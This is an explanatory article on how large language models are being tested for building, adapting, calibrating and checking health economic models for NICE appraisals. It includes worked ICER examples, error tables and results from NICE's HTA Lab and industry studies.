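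The wrong structure can change the ICER even if every input is correct. In the earlier cost table, care averages £1,200 a month but only £800 before the cancer progresses. Suppose the economic model has a single "alive" state, so the lung cancer drug's extra cost of £27,000 includes an extra year of care at the average rate. If patients spend that year before their cancer progresses, the correct extra cost is £4,800 lower, and the ICER falls from £30,000 to about £24,700, just below NICE's standard range.

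LLMs also make it easier to test several structures. *Transforming the Assessment of Uncertainty in Health Economic Models Using Generative AI* (2026) describes a system that tried more than 100 modelling approaches across two case studies. Two health economists who reviewed the work found it highly accurate. Testing many structures may be more useful than asking an LLM for the best one, since a committee could see how much the choice affects the results.

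### Survival after the trial ends

Suppose patients live an average of three years on the lung cancer drug and two on current care, with constant death rates. When the trial ends at two years, 51% of patients on the drug are still alive, and about half of the three years of average survival comes after that point. The trial data would fit equally well if the drug's benefit stopped at two years and the death rate rose to that of current care. Average survival would then fall to 2.5 years and, with care at £1,200 a month, the ICER would rise from £30,000 to about £36,000.

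Analysts usually fit several standard survival curves to the data and compare them using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. These scores cannot show which curve will be accurate beyond the end of the trial. Yet *Methods for Selecting Survival Extrapolations in Practice* (2024), a review of HTA decisions, found that statistical fit was the most common reason for choosing a curve. It also found no clear method for judging whether a curve was clinically plausible.

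Ishak and Caro (2025), in *AI-Assisted Time-to-Event Projection*, asked an LLM which fitted survival curve to use in an economic model. They told it to act as a clinical expert advising on an old trial of chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, and gave it a summary of the curves that included the predicted survival times and the best statistical fits.

The LLM recommended a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of survival time follows a bell curve. This curve predicted a median survival of 8.2 years, a mean of 22.6 years, and 10% of patients still alive after 51 years. The LLM called this optimistic but plausible for some younger patients, although its summary gave 25 to 35 years as the longest plausible survival.

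A log-normal curve with those values has 1% of patients alive after about 226 years. Stopping the curve at 30 years lowers the mean to about 12 years, so nearly half of the predicted survival came from the implausible tail. When Ishak and Caro asked about the tail, the LLM suggested three reasonable fixes: blending in death rates from the general population, assuming that survivors are cured after a certain point, or capping survival time. But it had not rejected the curve before they asked, so getting these fixes depended on an analyst noticing the problem.

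Extrapolating survival curves still takes analysts a lot of time. In *Evaluating the Impact of Large Language Models*, Henderson, Bilimoria and colleagues built a new cancer model with help from ChatGPT and Claude. They spent 13 of their 68.5 hours on extrapolation, more than on any other task. The total was 57% less than they estimated the work would take conventionally, but they did not test the accuracy of the result.

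### NICE's report on AI in economic modelling

In October 2025, the HTA Innovation Laboratory (HTA Lab), a NICE team that tests new methods outside live appraisals, published *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling*. Four NICE staff reviewed the research, held three workshops with economists and data scientists, and worked with two companies, Value Analytics Labs and Estima Scientific. One project adapted an Alzheimer's model from the US to the UK, and two others tested LLMs on writing and checking economic models.

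The research review found 25 relevant publications, of which 18 were primary studies. More than 90% of the 25 were conference abstracts from 2024 by commercial authors. The review's abstract, *Systematic literature review of the use of generative AI*, reports that only seven studies gave accuracy or error rates. The results were promising, but NICE warned of a high risk of bias. Companies that sell modelling services have little reason to present failed tests at a conference, and abstracts are too short for readers to check the results that are presented.

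NICE's *Summary of stakeholder engagement* (2025) reports a survey of 46 invited workshop participants, in which 54% thought LLMs had moderate or lower value for designing an economic model, while 63% saw high value in using them to replicate one. A separate survey of UK drug companies, which received only 13 responses, found more enthusiasm for using LLMs to design models and adapt them between countries.

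The report ends with 19 early principles, including using generative AI only where it adds clear value, keeping people involved at critical stages and making the analysis reproducible where possible. HTA Lab reports are exploratory and do not commit NICE to a position.

NICE also stated that it had "not knowingly" received a company's economic model built with generative AI. Because companies rarely disclose AI use, this is weak evidence that it had received none. NICE wrote in its 2026/27 plan, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, that it believes industry is using AI for several HTA tasks, but it did not identify any submission. It is also planning two pilots, according to its *HTA Lab projects*. In one, a company will use AI to redo a past submission, including the design of its economic model. In the other, an external group will review an AI-assisted submission.

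### Adapting an Alzheimer's model to the UK

Companies often build one economic model and then adapt it for each country. To test whether an LLM could help with this, the HTA Lab and Value Analytics Labs took the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review's US model of lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. They used ValueGen.AI, Value Analytics Labs' own tool, which runs on several LLMs.

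The tool first rebuilt the US model from the published report, and the new version gave an ICER of $360,000 per QALY, 53% higher than the original's $236,000. NICE attributes the gap mainly to different starting costs for each age group, which the models then multiplied by a factor for each health state. It adds that even a perfect copy may not match because drug discounts are often confidential. Confidential discounts seem a less convincing explanation here, since the original ICER and the information for the copy both came from the published report.

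Value Analytics Labs considered the copy good enough to continue, because the main aim was to adapt the economic model. With expert oversight, the team selected five inputs to change: the discount rate, background mortality, costs, utilities and the speed of disease progression. ValueGen.AI searched for public UK sources and updated the code once the team had settled on the values.

The adapted UK version gave ICERs between £190,000 and £250,000 per QALY, depending on whether utilities varied with age. These were higher than those in NICE's final draft guidance on lecanemab. Some difference was likely because the UK version was not a copy of the model NICE had used and may have included treatments or care pathways that do not fit the UK. NICE did not have enough information to identify the specific causes.

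The project showed that an LLM tool can do much of the work of adapting a model, but it did not show that the adapted model's results were accurate. Replacing the US costs may have removed the main cause of the first discrepancy, but any other error in the copy would have carried over. The team also set no accuracy threshold in advance and did not formally measure errors or correction time.

Lecanemab was an easy case in one respect, because the UK results were so far above NICE's standard range that even a large error would not have changed the conclusion. By contrast, an error of 53% would raise the lung cancer drug's ICER from £30,000 to almost £46,000.

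### Finding the inputs

Samur, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Feasibility Of Generative Artificial Intelligence In Replicating Health Economic Models*, used a GPT-4 version of ValueGen.AI to replicate a published Markov model of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. The tool extracted costs and utilities well from the original paper. It had more trouble with the health states and transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to another in each time step), which the original paper described only briefly. The tool misread some of these and produced conflicting states.

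The results improved considerably when the tool used a longer technical report on the same model, so poor reporting caused part of the problem. But even when the documents included the formulas, the tool could not extract all the calculations that adjust the probabilities to the model's time step.

Those calculations are easy to get wrong. If *p* is the probability of an event in a year and the risk is constant, the probability in each of *n* equal steps is

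$$p_{\text{step}} = 1 - (1 - p)^{1/n}$$

Suppose 40% of patients relapse within a year. In a model with monthly steps, the correct monthly probability of relapse is 4.2%. Dividing 40% by 12 gives 3.3%, which looks similar but would result in only 33% of patients relapsing within a year.

Finding inputs is harder when there is no single source document. *Benchmarking Generative AI Tools for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis (CEA) Model Input Curation*, a 2026 ISPOR conference study by Ganna, Wang and colleagues, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on finding five inputs for an existing depression model. Two reviewers scored the answers on eight criteria. ChatGPT and Claude each scored 10 out of 12, and Gemini scored 9. The tools lost points mainly for leaving out the uncertainty around a value or giving hard-to-trace citations, rather than for wrong values. All three led to similar cost-effectiveness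 results and finished within ten minutes.

This is encouraging, but five inputs from one economic model are a very small sample. The score also combines accuracy with qualities such as transparency, so 10 out of 12 does not mean that 83% of the values were right. Missing uncertainty estimates matter because analysts normally run an economic model thousands of times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, and an analyst who has only a single figure has to guess the range.

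Veljanoska and Szende got less accurate values from ChatGPT-4 for their Alzheimer's model. The utilities it gave were within about 10% of the published ones, and its figures for test accuracy were off by 1% to 9%. But its costs were up to twice the published costs, and its estimate of how many people develop mild cognitive impairment was about half the published figure. Costs vary a lot between countries and years, which may explain part of the error.

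A value can also be real and correctly cited but still a poor choice, because studies may report different utilities for the same health state. It therefore helps to ask the LLM for every candidate value it finds, with the patients, country and method used for each, instead of just one.

### Filling in values that a paper leaves out

Hawkins, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing cost-effectiveness models to life*, gave ChatGPT 5 a 2008 paper on the cost-effectiveness of venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and asked it to code the paper's economic model. The code ran without changes, but its results did not match the published ones. ChatGPT then identified three inputs that the paper had not fully reported: the relapse rate on placebo, background mortality and the price of venlafaxine. It offered to estimate them by "back-fitting", or adjusting the unknown values until the output agreed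 with the published results. With those estimates, the model's results matched the paper's.

Finding the gaps was useful, and the researchers could easily have missed them. But the match does not show that the three values are right, because different combinations can give the same total.

Suppose a drug halves the risk of a relapse of depression, and each relapse costs £4,000 to treat. A paper reports that the drug adds £200 to the cost per patient, but not its price *d* or the relapse rate on placebo *r*. The extra cost is

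$$\Delta C = d - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r \times 4{,}000$$

Both of these combinations match the paper:

| | Relapse rate on placebo | Drug price | Relapse costs avoided | Extra cost | Extra cost if the price falls to £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | £1,000 | £800 | £200 | −£700 |
| Second | 60% | £1,400 | £1,200 | £200 | −£1,100 |

The two versions give different results when the price changes. Published QALYs would help to choose between them, because the second combination prevents more relapses. But with a third unknown, such as mortality, several combinations might fit again. This matters for the venlafaxine model because Hawkins and colleagues suggest using it with current costs and in other countries.

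Back-fitting can also hide errors in the model's structure. If the first run failed partly because ChatGPT had misunderstood the structure, the three estimates would have shifted to compensate. The researchers inspected the code and rebuilt the model independently in R, which should catch coding errors but would not catch wrong inputs, since a second version with the same inputs should give the same results.

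The problem is much older than LLMs. *Nonidentifiability in Model Calibration and Implications for Medical Decision Making* (2018) fitted a three-state cancer model to survival data and found two sets of inputs that matched about equally well. A hypothetical treatment added 0.67 years of life with the first set and 0.31 years with the second. If the treatment cost £10,000 and patients had a utility of 0.7, the ICER would be about £21,000 with the first set and £46,000 with the second. Adding data on how many patients were in each living state removed the ambiguity.

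Calibrating an economic model means adjusting its inputs until its results fit a target, usually observed data such as cancer rates by age. Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, had an LLM calibrate an economic model of anal cancer. For each of ten age groups, the LLM proposed the yearly probability that a precancerous lesion would heal. Software ran the economic model and returned the errors for each group, and the LLM tried again, up to 15 times.

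The predicted cancer rates closely matched the real ones, but the probabilities jumped up and down between neighbouring age groups, which makes little clinical sense. Adding an instruction that healing must not become more likely with age removed the jumps. The fit got slightly worse but was still very close.

A further weakness of the venlafaxine exercise was that it fitted the inputs to another economic model's results, so even a perfect match would reproduce any error in that 2008 model. All three missing inputs should be available elsewhere: relapse rates from the placebo groups of trials, mortality from national statistics and drug prices from old price lists. Using those sources first would have made any remaining mismatch informative.

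### Replacing experts and patients

When no study reports a value, analysts often ask clinical experts to estimate it. An LLM is faster, and Ishak and Caro found its estimates of mean survival without chemotherapy (five to seven years) useful. But they had asked it to review the trial first, so its estimates were not an independent check on the data. As with screening, running the prompt several times does not replace asking several people.

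Researchers have also tested whether LLMs can predict patients' preferences. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples of each patient's choices between two cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. It predicted about 70% of each patient's other choices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a similar test on kidney transplants, GPT-4 was right 76% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80% after five.

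Both tests used synthetic patients whose answers were generated from real survey data. In the kidney study, a statistical model produced the answers, which may be more consistent than those of real people. GPT-4 also needed examples from each patient, so a company would still have to run a survey.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-5.4 and people chose between pairs of life stories that differed in features such as income, longevity and working conditions. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and the values it placed on several of the features were similar to people's.

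This suggests that LLMs might eventually help estimate how the public values different states of health. A utility also depends on how patients feel on a treatment. An LLM can repeat what earlier patients reported, but it cannot determine how much pain or fatigue a new drug causes.

Synthetic respondents may vary too little even when their average answers are right. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents from the characteristics of real participants in a European survey and compared the two groups' answers to 15 attitude questions. The real answers varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, and the synthetic ones along about five. The survey was not about health, but a similar loss of variety in utilities would make patients look too alike. An economic model could then miss a group that benefits much less from the drug.

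## Writing and checking the model's code

Once the company has chosen the economic model's structure and inputs, an LLM can now write the code in minutes, and the code usually runs. Checking that the results are right is harder, because many coding errors change the ICER without stopping the program.

### From a specification to a working model

Modellers usually start from a specification, a document that sets out the health states, the inputs, the formulas and the length of each time step, or cycle. A very small Markov model of lung cancer might look like this in R, a programming language for statistics:

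```
P <- matrix(c(0.94, 0.05, 0.01,    # from stable disease
              0,    0.94, 0.06,    # from worse disease
              0,    0,    1),      # from death
            nrow = 3, byrow = TRUE)
trace <- matrix(0, nrow = 121, ncol = 3)
trace[1, ] <- c(1, 0, 0)
for (t in 1:120) trace[t + 1, ] <- trace[t, ] %*% P
qalys <- sum(trace[1:120, ] %*% c(0.8, 0.6, 0)) / 12
```

The first three lines hold the monthly transition probabilities. A patient with stable disease has a 94% chance of staying stable, a 5% chance of getting worse and a 1% chance of dying. Everyone starts with stable disease, and the loop applies these probabilities 120 times, once for each month of a ten-year horizon. After two months, 88.4% of patients are stable, 9.4% have worse disease and 2.2% have died. The last line multiplies the time in each state by that state's utility. A full model also adds up costs, discounts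 future costs and health, and repeats the calculation for each treatment.

A partitioned survival model needs no transition probabilities, because the code calculates the share of patients in each state from the survival curves. If the fitted curves for overall and progression-free survival cross, the share with progressed disease becomes negative, and the program still adds up the costs.

In Excel, each cycle typically has its own row, with formulas that refer to the row above. The cancer model used in *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?* (Ribes, Szende and colleagues, 2026) has 24 sheets and about 91,000 cells with formulas. NICE considers LLMs better suited to R than to Excel, because an R script is already text, while software has to convert a spreadsheet into text first. In *Agentic artificial intelligence as a co-developer of health economic models*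 (2026), AI agents wrote the code for an Excel model of treatments for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but a person had to insert it into the workbook.

### Building the code piece by piece

*Artificial Intelligence to Automate Health Economic Modelling* (Reason, Rawlinson and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of an LLM on this task. The researchers had GPT-4 rebuild two published partitioned survival models, one for lung cancer and one for kidney cancer. They were from Estima Scientific and Bristol Myers Squibb, which funded the work.

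At the time, GPT-4 could handle only about 4,000 words of prompt and answer together, too few for a whole model, so the team wrote 33 prompts for the lung cancer model and 37 for the kidney cancer model. Each prompt covered one part of the model, such as a set of input values or the calculation of drug costs. A Python program sent the prompts in order and joined the answers into one script.

GPT-4 had access only to the current prompt, so it had no record of the variable names it had used in earlier pieces of code. The program solved this by adding the relevant earlier code to each prompt and sometimes asking GPT-4 to list the variables it had created. It also added instructions on how to use R's modelling functions and apply common assumptions. Without these instructions, GPT-4 had made mistakes with vial wastage, the cost of medicine left over in an opened vial.

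The team generated each model 15 times, because the code varied even with GPT-4's randomness setting at zero. Fourteen of the 15 lung cancer scripts had no errors. Nine of the 15 kidney cancer scripts were also error-free, although a person first had to simplify one dosing calculation. The error-free scripts gave ICERs within 1% of the published ones. The small differences arose partly because the R versions discounted weekly and the Excel versions annually.

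These results came from favourable conditions. Reason and colleagues had refined the prompts on the same two models, supplied ready-made survival curves and left out sensitivity analyses. They also graded errors by how long an economist took to fix them, and counted anything under two minutes as minor. The time needed to fix an error is a poor guide to its effect on a funding decision, because even a serious error such as an inverted hazard ratio takes seconds to correct once someone has found it.

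Newer pipelines also run the code as they write it. In a test for NICE's HTA Lab, Estima's software prompted the LLM to build a small part of the model, run it and check whether the output made sense before moving on. If one part names a utility `u_worse` and a later part calls it `utility_worse`, R stops with an error message, the software passes the message back, and the LLM corrects the name. This loop repairs code that crashes, but a wrong formula can run without producing an error message.

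An alternative is to have the LLM write less code. *Where Not to Use AI in Health Economic Modeling* (2026) describes a platform that uses AI to prepare a structured specification and existing, validated software to calculate the results from it. That should prevent many programming errors, but the software will still produce results if the specification is wrong.

### Errors that do not stop the code

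This example uses the lung cancer drug with an ICER of £30,000. It assumes that death rates are constant and that costs build up evenly, at £10,000 for each year of life on current care and about £15,700 on the new drug. The code still runs with any of the errors in this table.

| Error | Correct ICER | ICER with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly death rates used as probabilities, both arms | £30,200 | £28,400 |
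| The same error, new drug only | £30,200 | £35,700 |
| Monthly costs charged every four weeks | £30,000 | £32,500 |
| QALYs discounted twice, costs once | £30,600 | £34,800 |
| Utilities of the two arms swapped | £30,000 | £67,500 |

The correct figure varies a little because the first two rows use yearly cycles and the fourth includes discounting.

A rate and a probability are easy to confuse. Patients on current care live two years on average, which corresponds to a death rate *r* of 0.5 a year. The probability of dying within a year is lower, because the number of patients still at risk falls as people die:

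$$p = 1 - e^{-r} = 1 - e^{-0.5} = 0.39$$

Using 0.5 as the probability shortens average survival on current care from 2.0 years to 1.5. The same mistake shortens survival on the new drug from 3.0 years to 2.5, so the gain stays at about one year and the ICER barely changes. If the mistake is only in the code for the new drug, the ICER rises above NICE's standard range. With monthly cycles, the error almost disappears because a small rate and its corresponding probability are nearly equal.

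The wrong cycle length can be just as hard to spot. A year contains 13 four-week cycles, so a model that applies a monthly cost in each one counts 13 months of costs a year. Double discounting might happen if an LLM writes code that discounts the QALYs and then passes them to a function that discounts them again. If the code also discounts the costs twice, the ICER rises only to £31,200, which is even less likely to attract attention.

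The swapped utilities make the new drug look much worse, so the company would probably investigate. It has less reason to investigate an error that makes its drug look better.

Some inputs must also be on a particular scale. The R code for a cancer model in *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) enters the drug's effect on progression as −1.10, the logarithm of a hazard ratio of 0.33. Entering 0.33 instead would give a hazard ratio of 1.39 (e^0.33), so the drug would appear to speed up progression. A separate term weakens the effect to a hazard ratio of 0.52 in patients whose illness already limits their activity. If an LLM left that term out, the code would still run, but the drug would appear equally effective in all patients.

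### Tests on published models

Estima Scientific tested its pipeline for NICE by rebuilding a Markov model from NG215, the NICE guideline on medicines associated with dependence or withdrawal symptoms. Estima put a high-level outline in a Word document and the inputs in a spreadsheet, taking both from the published analysis. It then ran the pipeline with Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o.

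A line-by-line check of the rebuilt model found three errors in 1,500 lines of R. Total costs and QALYs still differed from the original model's by 23% with Sonnet 3.5 and 37% with Sonnet 3.7, but the rebuilt model led to the same conclusions about cost-effectiveness. GPT-4o could not complete the rebuild, and had succeeded with only one of the three simpler models that Estima tried first.

Estima attributed most of the difference to assumptions and modelling approaches rather than coding errors. This is plausible because an outline leaves an LLM much more to guess than the detailed prompts that Reason and colleagues wrote. It would also explain why the newer Sonnet was further from the original, since better coding ability does not help an LLM guess the original modellers' assumptions. Sonnet 3.7 came closest on the three simpler models. The pipeline listed its assumptions in a technical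 report, so an economist could at least review them.

Results looked far better in a later test. Amdahl and Grindley (2026), in *Rapid and High-Fidelity Replication of Economic Models*, used a tool from their employer, the consultancy Avalere Health, to rebuild seven models. Total QALYs were off by 0.1% on average and at most 1.1%, and total costs by 0.6% on average and at most 5.9%. Net monetary benefit was off by 2.0% on average, but by 19% in the worst case. Few papers describe a model as completely as these were described. The researchers chose three of the models partly for how well the original papers reported them, and wrote the other four themselves to cover difficult cases.

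Software companies and consultancies ran most of these tests, often on their own products:

| Test | Who ran it | Models rebuilt | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason and colleagues | Estima Scientific and Bristol Myers Squibb | 2 | ICERs within 1% in error-free scripts |
| NICE, NG215 | Estima Scientific | 1 | Total costs and QALYs off by 23% to 37% |
| Amdahl and Grindley | Avalere Health | 7 | QALYs off by 0.1% on average, net monetary benefit by up to 19% |

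In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Automated Health Economic Model Development*, Patel and Cook (2026) tested their own framework at another company, Peritia. The framework's versions of four models had ICERs within 10% of the published ones and took 30% to 40% less time to build. Patel and Cook describe a 10% difference as normal when people rebuild a model independently, but it is still large for a drug whose ICER is near the cost-effectiveness threshold.

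Peer-reviewed evidence is scarce. *Generative AI in Health Economic Modelling* (Imre, Németh and colleagues, 2026) screened 800 records, excluded conference abstracts and found five studies. All were small demonstrations using GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5. Between 60% and 100% of the generated code was free of errors, and ICERs differed from the published values by under 1% to 28%. Two studies did not provide enough detail to be repeated. None of the five reported the expert time needed to develop the prompts and pipeline, so the time savings may be smaller than they look.

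### Why a small error in QALYs can change the decision

Most of these tests compare total costs and QALYs, but the ICER depends on the differences between treatments. Suppose current care costs £20,000 and yields 5.0 QALYs, while a new treatment costs £32,000 and yields 5.5. The new treatment costs £12,000 more and yields 0.5 more QALYs, so the ICER is £24,000 per QALY. This table shows what happens if the code gets the QALYs wrong by 5%.

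| Error | QALYs, new treatment | QALYs, current care | Extra QALYs | ICER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | £24,000 |
| New treatment 5% too high | 5.775 | 5.0 | 0.775 | £15,484 |
| New treatment 5% too low | 5.225 | 5.0 | 0.225 | £53,333 |
| Both 5% too high | 5.775 | 5.25 | 0.525 | £22,857 |

The correct ICER is just below NICE's range of £25,000 to £35,000, and it stays there when both arms contain the same error. An error in only one arm can push the ICER far above the range or make the treatment look much more cost-effective than it is.

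The size of the effect depends on how large the total is compared with the difference. If ε is the percentage error in the new treatment's QALYs, then

$$\text{error in extra QALYs} = \varepsilon \times \frac{Q_{\text{new}}}{\Delta Q} = 5\% \times \frac{5.5}{0.5} = 55\%$$

Any percentage error in the new treatment's QALYs is therefore 11 times as large in the extra QALYs. Even a 1.1% error, the largest that Amdahl and Grindley found, would move the ICER to about £21,400 or £27,300, depending on its direction, if it affected only the new treatment.

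Net monetary benefit also depends on differences, but a percentage error in it can be misleading. At £25,000 per QALY, the new treatment's extra health is worth £12,500 and costs £12,000, so the net benefit is £500. An error of just 0.1% in the treatment's total QALYs changes this by about £140, or 28%. A 19% error may therefore mean only that a treatment is close to the threshold.

The figures for NG215 are hard to interpret for the same reason. The ICER would not have changed if every cost and QALY total had been 23% too high, but if only the new treatment's QALYs had been 23% too low, the treatment in the example would have appeared to harm patients. NICE reported the size of the deviations but not their direction, and warned that differences this large could matter elsewhere.

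*Important Considerations in the Selection of AI Tools* (2026) reports a more useful measure, the extra QALYs as a percentage of the published figure. It compared Claude and GPT-5.5 on published models, including a cancer model with three alternative structures.

| Structure | Claude | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Partitioned survival | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| State-transition, three states | 105.8% | 82.5% |
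| State-transition, five states | 98.0% | 103.7% |

If the treatment's extra QALYs in the example were estimated at 82.5% of their true value, its ICER would rise from £24,000 to about £29,100. At 105.8%, it would fall to about £22,700. Two current LLMs could therefore produce ICERs on opposite sides of £25,000 for the same drug.

### How often people make errors

Models built by people are a low standard to compare AI against, because they often contain errors. In *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models*, Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues (2020) examined all 41 company submissions in the single-drug appraisals that NICE completed in 2017, and only two had no reported errors.

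| Reported errors | Submissions |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 1 to 4 | 19 |
| 5 to 9 | 16 |
| More than 10 | 4 |

Transcription errors and logic errors each made up 29% of the total, and computational errors another 25%. Every company had validated its model in some way before submitting it. In eight appraisals, the errors were important enough to appear in NICE's final document, although NICE recommended all eight drugs. The true number of errors is probably higher, because this study could count only those in NICE's public documents.

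In Reason and colleagues' test, 23 of the 30 scripts had no errors before anyone corrected them. But the scripts covered only the main analysis of two models with a simple structure, and GPT-4 received the inputs and survival curves. A company's submission also has to include scenarios, subgroups and thousands of runs to test uncertainty, which create more opportunities for error.

### NICE's test of AI as a checker

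The HTA Lab also asked Value Analytics Labs to test whether an LLM could check a model. The test used an Excel model of two asthma treatment strategies, which NICE staff had built for a guideline. A Python program changed the inputs, Excel recalculated the results, and OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether the results had changed as expected.

The 14 tests come from NICE's *Validation checklist* (2025). They include setting all costs to zero, which should make total costs zero, and setting all utilities to 1, which should make QALYs equal life years. Raising the death rate should increase deaths, and making the treatments equally effective should give them equal health outcomes.

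The asthma model passed 12 tests. Of the remaining two, one did not apply because the model included no side effects for the treatment. The LLM correctly failed the model on the second, because a person had forgotten to reset the utilities for different ages and sexes when setting up the test. The model passed once someone corrected this.

This is weak evidence that an LLM can find errors in a model. As Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Generative AI Automate Health Economic Model Verification?*, the asthma model had already passed NICE's checks. A program that automatically marked every test as passed would have agreed with the human reviewer every time.

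The checklist also misses many errors. A model that discounts QALYs twice will pass the test that sets the discount rate to zero, because discounting at 0% has no effect, however often it is applied. It will also pass the test that raises the discount rate, because the results will still fall. Setting utilities to 1 would reveal the error only if the model compared the QALYs with life years discounted once. A model that charges monthly costs every four weeks will pass the test that sets costs to zero, because the total is zero whether it charges them 12 or 13 times a year. A model that uses a rate as a probability will pass the test that raises the death rate, because deaths will still increase.

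NICE acknowledges that the exercise left out harder tests that modellers commonly use, such as swapping the inputs of the two arms or changing the survival curves. Swapping all the inputs should swap the results too. If it doesn't, a formula for one treatment is probably using a value from the other. But the test cannot reveal that someone originally typed the two utilities into the wrong cells. Changing the survival curves may also require changing the model's structure, which could be harder for an LLM.

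*AI-Driven ISPOR-SMDM Validation of an Excel-Based Cost-Effectiveness Model* (Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test in which Value Analytics Labs used its own tool to review an AI-generated model of semaglutide for a liver disease. The model passed all 25 of its built-in checks and all 11 tests with extreme values, but a review of its structure found errors that these simple checks had missed. The model included a 12% yearly rate of stopping treatment but never used it. It also applied the drug's cost to every living patient, including those at disease stages that should not have received the drug.

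The model's ICER was about $10,000, compared with more than $42,000 in a published study. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the model's lower drug price. The model also counted the drug's cost for too many patients, which raised its ICER, so correcting that error alone would have widened the gap.

### Looking for planted errors

A better way to test a checker is to plant errors in a model and count how many the checker finds. Ribes and colleagues, who work at the consultancy Genesis Research, made 72 copies of their cancer model, each with one error, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review each copy three times. They also tested it on a copy with all 72 errors. *Off-the-Shelf LLM, Human Expert, or Purpose-Built Agent?* (Srivastava, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent made by the authors' company, ConnectHEOR, with an ordinary LLM and two senior health economists.

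| Checker | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, one error per workbook | 58 of 72 (81%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all errors in one workbook | 33 of 72 (46%) |
| ConnectHEOR's agent | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Two economists, five-hour limit | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Ordinary LLM, unable to run the workbook | 18 of 40 (45%) |

For Claude, an error counted as found if at least two of the three reviews detected it. Counting errors that any review detected raises the first figure only to 89%, because the reviews mostly missed the same errors. All 14 errors that Claude missed in the single-error workbooks were valid formulas that gave believable numbers. Some of these, such as a wrongly copied utility, are impossible to spot from the workbook alone. Ribes and colleagues suggest giving the LLM the source documents, but did not test this.

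The agent's biggest advantage over the ordinary LLM was on logic errors that appear only when the workbook recalculates. It found 9 of 10, while the LLM found 2 and the economists found 5. Only 31% of the LLM's warnings were correct, compared with 85% of the agent's.

The comparison with people is less convincing. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the economists would probably have found more errors if they had been given the days that companies normally allow for this work. In their earlier test, *AI Agent for Automated Quality Check of MS Excel Based Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2026), human reviewers found 80% of the planted errors.

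Agents still often miss errors that take judgement about the disease or treatment to detect. In *Automated Technical Verification of Health Economic Models Using a Generative-AI Agent*, Pandey, Kaur and Singh (2026) planted 120 errors in 25 models and compared their agent with three experienced modellers. The agent found 88% of the errors and took nine minutes per model, compared with about six hours for the modellers. It most often missed unsuitable survival extrapolations and badly specified comparators, which are among the errors that can change an ICER most.

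Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *Automated Quality Control of Health Economic Excel Models* (Verhoek, Serip and Zhang, 2026), by a team at AstraZeneca, tested a Claude agent on four real industry models instead. The agent found every major and moderate problem that human reviewers had reported, and some they had missed. But the comparison leaves out any errors that both the agent and the reviewers overlooked.

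Independent evidence may come from a University of Oslo study, *A Structured AI Code-Review Framework for Validating R-Based Cost-Effectiveness Models* (Geisler, 2026), which is comparing an AI agent with human modellers in reviewing the same R models. The tests include checking that a drug with no effect produces no benefit and that the shares of patients in all health states add up to 100%. The human reviews were still pending in November 2026.

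Another way to check a model is to build it twice and investigate any difference in the results. Companies often lack time for this, and Reason and colleagues suggest an LLM could write the second version. *Developing and Evaluating an AI-Assisted Agentic Pipeline for Excel-to-R Migration* (2026) reports that converting Excel models to R with AI revealed errors that manual review had missed and cut the work from two weeks to two hours per model. If the LLM works from the specification rather than copying the original formulas, the second version can expose double discounting or a reference to the wrong arm, but not a wrong input that both versions share.

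## Extracting and analysing patient data from medical records

Some inputs to an economic model, such as survival on the current treatment, come from the records of patients in routine care. If some hospitals already use the new lung cancer drug, analysts may also use these records to compare patients on the two treatments. Doctors write the records to treat patients and to bill for the work, so researchers first have to turn them into data. LLMs can now do much of this, and in tests they often perform nearly as well as trained staff. Errors do the most damage when they occur more often in one treatment group than in the other, because they can then hide a real benefit or make one appear where there is none.

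| Step | What an LLM can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choose diagnosis codes | Propose a list | Invented, missing or overly broad codes |
| Select patients | Check records against the criteria | People without the disease enter the study |
| Extract facts from notes | Return the stage, the date of progression or the reason for stopping treatment | Wrong dates, silence recorded as "no" |
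| Write the analysis code | Produce R or Python code | Follow-up starts on the wrong date |
| Compare the groups | Suggest and run adjustments for differences between patients | Extraction errors differ between the groups |

NICE lists structuring free text, selecting patients and estimating treatment effects among the uses of AI it knows of, but says that listing a use does not mean accepting it.

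### Choosing the diagnosis codes

Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from standard lists such as the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose tenth edition uses C34 for lung cancer. Researchers list the codes that define a disease, and software selects every patient who has at least one of them. The study misses patients if the list lacks a code, and it wrongly includes people whose cancer was cured years ago if the list contains Z85.1, which records a past lung cancer. C34 does not distinguish the main types of lung cancer, so in studies of many drugs someone still has to read the notes.

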